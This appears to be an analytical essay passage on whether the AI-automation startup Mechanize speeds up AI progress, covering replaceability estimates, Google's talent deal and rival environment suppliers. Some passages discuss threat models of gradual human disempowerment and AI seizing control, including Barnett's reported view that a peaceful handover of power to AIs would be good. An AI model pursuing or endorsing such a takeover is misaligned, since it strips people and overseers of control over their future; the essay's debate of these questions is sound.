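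The founders conceded that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but answered that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. Their claim is therefore limited to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming benefits. Drago called this unfalsifiable, because one can always say that an abandoned technology was not important enough. That seems too harsh in the case of cloning, whose benefits would be slow because cloned children take as long to grow up as any others. Still, after setting aside technologies with substitutes and those with slow returns, the founders have few cases left on which to test their rule. Their evidence makes it plausible that somebody will eventually build AI that can do most jobs, but gives much less support to the idea that nobody's choices affect when or how.

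### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett's online comments rely much less on inevitability. When Mechanize announced it would focus on software engineering, critics on the EA Forum were alarmed because AI that writes software can also help build better AI. Barnett replied that he thought a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster, was unlikely. He did not expect automating software engineers to bring extremely large gains beyond the large share of office wages they earn.

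He added that he would probably defend the work even if he expected such an explosion. Faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. One critic asked why he didn't at least wait until progress stalled, since AI was already moving incredibly fast. On Barnett's view, though, waiting would lead to more deaths even when AI is already advancing quickly.

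His co-founders held similar views. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI at 2045 or later and dismissed an intelligence explosion as implausible, though they expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. Mowshowitz thought the date of superintelligence was a central point of disagreement, because automating ordinary jobs lets people benefit from AI in the meantime if superintelligence is far off, but leaves less time to make it safe if it is near. He disagreed strongly with the founders but thought their beliefs explained why they had started the company.

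Besiroglu accepted in the same interview that an intelligence explosion would be quite likely if AGI arrived by 2027. Part of the founders' case for speeding up AI therefore depended on a forecast that AI progress would be slow, and that forecast would become less reliable the more their company succeeded.

The founders and their critics also disagree about how people would live once AI did their jobs. Earlier in 2025, Barnett had put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The founders expect people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead, and they point out that governments already redistribute huge amounts of income. Drago replied that governments with oil money often neglect citizens whose work they don't need. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the October essay, makes a similar objection, though it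 largely agrees with the founders that technology shapes society. It argues that if this is true, we should worry about a technology that frees governments from depending on their citizens' labour.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thought the founders were rationalising. He had criticised the launch, saying they had no sensible answer to gradual disempowerment, meaning people's slow loss of influence as AI takes over their work. After the October essay, he brought up a 2023 comment in which Barnett had described much the same danger. In Barnett's scenario, people hand power to AI systems whose values then drift, until humans lose control or die out. Barnett had called this "very bad", but thought people might use AI to foresee it and act against it. Kulveit saw the essay as a sign that Barnett had forgotten his own arguments against inevitability.

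Barnett answered that he still largely agreed with the old comment but had worded it badly. He objects to AIs seizing power by force, not to people handing it over through legal and economic means, and he had written in 2023 that a peaceful takeover would be good. The old comment shows that he once thought people could influence what follows automation, but not that he thought they could prevent automation itself, which he already expected. Another commenter believed the founders had held their views well before Mechanize existed. If so, they can't have adopted those views to justify the company, though they may still have become less willing to question them.

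### Faster, or replaceable?

Barnett's defence works only if Mechanize has a timing effect, meaning that AI capabilities arrive earlier because of its work. Suppose it brings full automation forward by t days. Let b be the value of having the cures and the wealth a day sooner, and h the harm from having a day less to prepare. The company's net effect is then:

t × (b − h)

If other companies would have supplied equally good environments just as soon, t is zero, and Mechanize does no harm but also brings no cure sooner. If t is ten, the company deserves credit for ten days of benefits and blame for ten days of added risk. As with the engineer's job at a frontier lab, partial replaceability reduces the good and the harm by the same proportion, so the net effect is good only if b is larger than h, meaning that faster progress is good overall.

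Some invented figures can illustrate the tradeoff. About 165,000 people die every day. If full automation would prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it one day sooner saves about 16,500 lives. If losing that day of preparation raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. On these numbers the founders are right to hurry, but only if we ignore everyone who might have been born later. Either way, someone who thinks a day matters this much can't treat the company's effect on the date as trivial.

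The October essay allows that Mechanize's work could have some effect. The founders described the only real choice as "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait for others". They wrote that barriers can delay a technology, and they ended by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Their position is consistent if they mean that somebody will automate all work eventually, that Mechanize will make it happen sooner, and that sooner is better. Inevitability still matters to this argument, because if nobody can prevent full automation, critics can blame Mechanize only for the harm caused by its arriving early, not for all its consequences. But on this reading, the founders can't also claim that someone else would have done the same work at the same time.

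Drago asked why a company would need to recruit people to bring about something inevitable. He compared the founders to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one. The founders can easily answer that they are recruiting to get there sooner. Drago's point about talent is harder to answer for anyone who thinks Mechanize is replaceable. He noted that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add half a billion to hire him. If few people can push the field forward, the engineers who join Mechanize may be hard to replace. But the offer is weak evidence for this, because a researcher can be worth that much to Meta for helping it beat its rivals, even if AI as a whole would advance nearly as fast without him.

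Several critics accepted that full automation may be inevitable but argued that its timing still matters. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a car going at 60 miles an hour will certainly stop, but the passengers care whether it brakes or hits a wall. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the British Empire, whose larger colonies were always going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. The author doesn't want to stop American AI progress unilaterally and thinks the odds of a good future are decent, but argues that speeding up leaves society less time to prepare. The author concedes that this may be worth it, but says the founders should argue for it properly. Their essay is mostly about inevitability, with only a few short paragraphs on why full automation would be good.

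Mechanize could also be defended as changing the direction of AI development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed it as a step towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence, which he thought was likely to be very dangerous. If he was right, the company might reduce risk even while speeding up automation. But Ngo said the announcement described one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. The founders wanted models to coordinate with others and complete long projects without clear criteria for success, skills useful for almost anything. The following month the founders turned to software engineering, which weakened the defence further because AI companies can use better programming models in their own research.

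### A startup that might fail

One EA Forum commenter, not one of the company's founders, thought the controversy was out of proportion. The commenter argued that startups often announce wildly ambitious goals and typically fail to reach them, and that much larger companies, including Tesla and Alphabet, were also trying to automate labour. The commenter saw no realistic chance that Mechanize would speed up AGI by more than a negligible amount.

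Another participant had had a similar thought but was unsure about it. This person replied that intentions matter and that it is reasonable to tell people they are making a mistake even if they will probably fail, but added that some critics seemed to be reacting as though the company had already had a huge impact.

The commenter's point about Tesla and Alphabet is a form of the replaceability argument, but the point about failure is different, because a startup that fails has no effect on the pace of AI whether or not anyone would have replaced it. The founders can hardly use this defence, since they were asking investors and engineers to bet on their success. Mechanize was also at least good enough to interest a frontier lab, since Google completed a deal for its talent in September 2026, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026).

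A small chance of success can also have a sizeable expected effect. If Mechanize had only a 1% chance of bringing full automation forward by a month, the average speed-up would be about seven hours. With the invented figures above, seven hours would save nearly 5,000 lives through earlier cures and lose more than 2,000 through added risk.

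## What evidence could show whether a small entrant changes the pace of AI?

An estimate of Mechanize's timing effect is more useful if it breaks the effect into parts that somebody could measure. For a company that supplies one input to AI development, such as RL environments, a simple version is:

days gained per year = 365 × the input's share of progress × the entrant's share of that input × the fraction nobody else would have supplied

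The input's share of progress is how much slower AI would advance without that input. The last term, like 1 − pr for a worker, is the fraction of the company's contribution that rivals would not have replaced. It depends on the period measured. If rivals would have filled the gap after three months, the term is about a quarter over the first year and zero after that.

If environments account for 10% of AI progress, the entrant supplies 1% of them, and 20% of what it supplies would not have come from anyone else, then it brings AI forward by about 0.07 days a year, or a little under two hours. If those three figures are 30%, 10% and 50% instead, it brings AI forward by about 5.5 days a year. Both sets of figures are illustrations, but neither is absurd, and the second result is 75 times the first. The entrant's share of environments accounts for most of the gap, because raising it from 1%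 to 10% multiplies the result by 10, while the other two changes multiply it by 3 and 2.5.

It isn't obvious how to measure that share. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) described Mechanize's approach as quality first and quantity second. If quality matters as much as they think, a company could make 1% of the world's training tasks but 10% of the useful ones. They had environments to sell, so they had a commercial interest in emphasizing quality.

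The formula also assumes that each input contributes separately to progress. But an environment is useless without the computing power to train on it, and a lab that lost either might make little progress, so the shares of progress attributed to each can add up to more than 100%. The formula also omits spillovers, such as engineers taking what they learned to another company, other suppliers imitating the entrant, and rivals spending more because they feel threatened. These would mostly make the entrant's effect larger, but a startup that hires people away from a frontier lab may slow that lab down.

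### Two estimates for comparison

The LessWrong post *a botec estimating the effects of an ai capabilities project* (a "botec" is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) tries to estimate the harm from a much smaller piece of work. An engineer building a tool to automate part of coding had doubted that the project could do significant harm. The post assumes that a project of this kind takes 400 hours, a fifth of a working year, and that such work speeds up AI and so makes extinction more likely. On those assumptions, people now alive would lose about 17 years of life in total because of the project, or 370 hours for every hour worked.

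The seventeen years attributed to ten weeks' work, spread over eight billion people, come to less than a tenth of a second each. Nobody can check an effect this small by watching what happens to AI afterwards, so the estimate depends entirely on its assumptions.

Commenters attacked several of them. One said the reasoning would condemn every improvement in computing, and that the author hadn't shown that this particular project would speed anything up. The author replied that the aim was to estimate the effect of a typical small project. Another commenter said the calculation left out the benefits, and that anything looks bad if you count only the harm. The author couldn't think of a benefit of comparable size, but then noticed a flaw in the analysis. If nobody can change the odds that advanced AI turns out safe, getting it sooner might be good, because people would enjoy the benefits for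 longer if it went well. Barnett defends Mechanize with a similar argument.

A further objection was that the danger comes mainly from advancing the frontier of research, mostly at the big labs, and that the average project might even slow AI down by distracting people from that work. The author accepted that, if so, an average over all projects would be a poor guide to the effect of this one. The same would be true of Mechanize, which builds environments for frontier models and so is more likely than a typical side project to affect the most capable systems.

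A delay at Anthropic, a much larger developer, offers a comparison. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate of the effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

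By comparison, 5.5 days a year looks high for a startup with a few dozen staff. At that rate, Mechanize would move AI about twice as far in a year as a six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic, one of the leading labs. This is possible, since good environments could be scarcer than pretraining time, but someone who believes it should have a reason. The two-hour figure seems easier to believe, as it is about a thirtieth of the effect of Anthropic's delay. Both comparisons depend on the accuracy of the forecasters' model.

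The same model gives much larger effects when a delay recurs. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. If that continued throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait.

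A six-week delay to one model therefore sets AI progress back by a few days, while a two-week delay to every model sets it back by about a month. If this is right, a supplier that improves one training run has little lasting effect, but one that makes every new model a little better could matter much more than the formula implies.

### What Google's offer shows

Mechanize was still small in early 2026. On 24 April it announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. On 2 May it published GBA Eval, a test in which an AI agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. An emulator lets one machine run software made for another, in this case games for a handheld console from 2001. According to Epoch AI, one set of tests feeds a fixed sequence of button presses to the new emulator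 and to an established one, then compares the resulting video frame by frame. Others check the sound and general behaviour.

Google's models did badly in the June results listed in CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval*. Its best entry, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1%, compared with 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

On 5 August Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize. Four people familiar with the talks put the deal at more than $1.5 billion and said the terms could still change, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. The proposal was a talent-and-licence deal, in which a large company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes a plan in which Mechanize would keep its technology and give Google a non-exclusive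 licence, so Mechanize could still sell to others.

The deal was complete by 12 September, according to Sina, relaying another Business Insider report. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too. Mechanize had a new chief executive and expected to keep operating. Sina described the financial terms as public but gave only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, which may not be what Google paid.

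Even as an asking price, the figure suggests that the team's skills were scarce. In April investors had valued the whole company at $500 million. Less than four months later Google was discussing three times as much for some of the staff and a non-exclusive licence. Google can also hire AI researchers for far less. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that in May Google agreed to pay roughly $100 million for a licence from another startup, Contextual AI, and more than 20 of its researchers, which is under $5 million a researcher. The Mechanize figure comes to more than $40 million for every person at the company, including those who stayed. It is hard to see why Google would have considered paying that if it could easily have found the same skills elsewhere.

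But a price reflects what something is worth to the buyer, and Google was behind. Suppose the deal lets Google catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding six months sooner, and that this is worth $2 billion in sales. Then $1.5 billion is a sensible price even if all those sales come from customers who would otherwise have used a rival's model, and the world's best coding model arrives when it would have without the deal. The same objection applied to Meta's billion-dollar offer to a single researcher.

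Google had already spent about $2.4 billion in 2025 on a similar deal with Windsurf, which made a coding tool, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*. A year later it was still behind. It might have been further behind without Windsurf, but the deal shows that Google can spend billions on coding talent without taking the lead.

The deal could even slow the frontier slightly if OpenAI or Anthropic had been relying on Mechanize's engineers, who now work for a competitor with weaker coding models. Or it could speed the frontier up if the leaders respond to a stronger Google by spending more and releasing models sooner. Critics of Anthropic made that argument about its effect on OpenAI.

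### Could other suppliers have filled the gap?

Plenty of companies now sell what Mechanize sells. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments for training and testing AI agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Its backers included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces, with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the investors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Both rounds were larger than the one Mechanize announced in April. Mercor bought a third supplier, Deeptune, in July (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*), though Deeptune's environments may reach the same customers through Mercor.

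If Mechanize had never existed, labs would have had other sources of training environments. Whether Mechanize made a difference depends on whether those environments would have been as good. Its founders think most environments are poor, so they would say no. Fundraising can't settle this, because investors may be paying for growth in the market as a whole, and a company with $40 million can still make mediocre tasks.

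Another problem with using today's rivals as evidence is that some of them may exist, or have found it easier to raise money, because Mechanize helped show there was a market. If so, we can't assume they would have been there to replace it. A supplier that was already building similar environments before April 2025 is better evidence than one that started afterwards.

Labs can also make environments themselves. They have the engineers, and they know better than any outsider what their models can't yet do. When they buy environments instead, it is usually because those engineers are busy. If a lab loses a supplier and moves ten people from other research to build environments, it replaces the environments but slows the other research.

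AI may make that cost much smaller. Because an environment is mostly software, coding agents could set up the simulated computer, invent variations on a task and draft the tests, leaving people to check that the grader rewards good work and can't be fooled. If checking is the slow part, as Mechanize's emphasis on quality suggests, automation would make ordinary environments cheap but do little to replace the best ones. If agents learn to check well too, a supplier's advantage may last only until the next generation of models, and a supplier whose environments help models write better code would be helping to make itself replaceable.

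### Tests that could settle it

A lab that buys training environments could measure their value by training the same model three times with the same computing power, once with the supplier's environments, once without them, and once with the best substitute it could buy or build. The gap between the first two runs shows how useful the environments are. Replaceability depends on the gap between the first and third runs, which is usually smaller.

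The lab could then convert that gap into time. If its models normally gain 20 points a year on some coding test, a one-point lead over the substitute is worth about 18 days of progress. The test should be very different from the environments, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect training on similar tasks. The lab's 18-day gain is also a gain for AI as a whole only if the lab is at the frontier or its progress pushes others to go faster.

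Only the labs can run this comparison at full scale. They probably already do something like it with smaller models when deciding what to buy, but the results may not hold for larger ones. They have little reason to publish the results, since publishing would show competitors which suppliers are worth paying for.

Rougher evidence could come from how customers respond when a supplier departs. If another lab was buying from Mechanize when the founding team left in July 2026, it might have moved its orders to Bespoke Labs within a few weeks and carried on as before, which would mean Mechanize was close to replaceable. If it instead postponed a training run or took engineers off other projects, Mechanize was harder to replace. Labs have the purchasing records and training schedules that would show this, and rival suppliers would have noticed new orders. It isn't a clean experiment, because Mechanize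 is still in business and may have kept its customers supplied. A supplier's overnight shutdown would provide better evidence.

Prices and delivery times after several suppliers disappeared at once would help too. If prices barely moved, other companies must have been able to expand easily, but not if prices doubled and labs had to wait six months. This responsiveness is the elasticity of supply, which O'Keeffe-O'Donovan used to estimate how replaceable workers are. Prices also rise when labs want more environments, so an economist would need the quantities and delivery dates as well. Those are in private contracts between labs and suppliers. Investors see some of the revenue figures, but probably not enough to tell whether supply fell or demand rose.

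Outsiders can at least measure how soon rivals match a product, for example by comparing when Mechanize released GBA Eval with when another company publishes a software task that is as long and as carefully graded. A short gap would suggest that the work was easy to copy, but it wouldn't prove that anyone else would have thought of it. Better evidence for that would be two companies releasing similar products before either had seen the other's, as with Bell and Gray's telephones.

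Public benchmarks can also help distinguish one lab catching up with its rivals from faster progress across the field. If Google's coding scores jump over the next year while the best score from any lab keeps rising at its old rate, the deal probably helped Google but did little to speed up AI as a whole. If the best score also starts rising faster, the deal might be part of the reason, but so might many other things, including Google's own work on coding tools.

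Benchmarks can't detect a gain of two hours, and probably can't detect one of five days, because labs release major models weeks or months apart. Only a controlled comparison inside a lab could detect an effect that small, and the lab would have to repeat the training runs several times to rule out chance.
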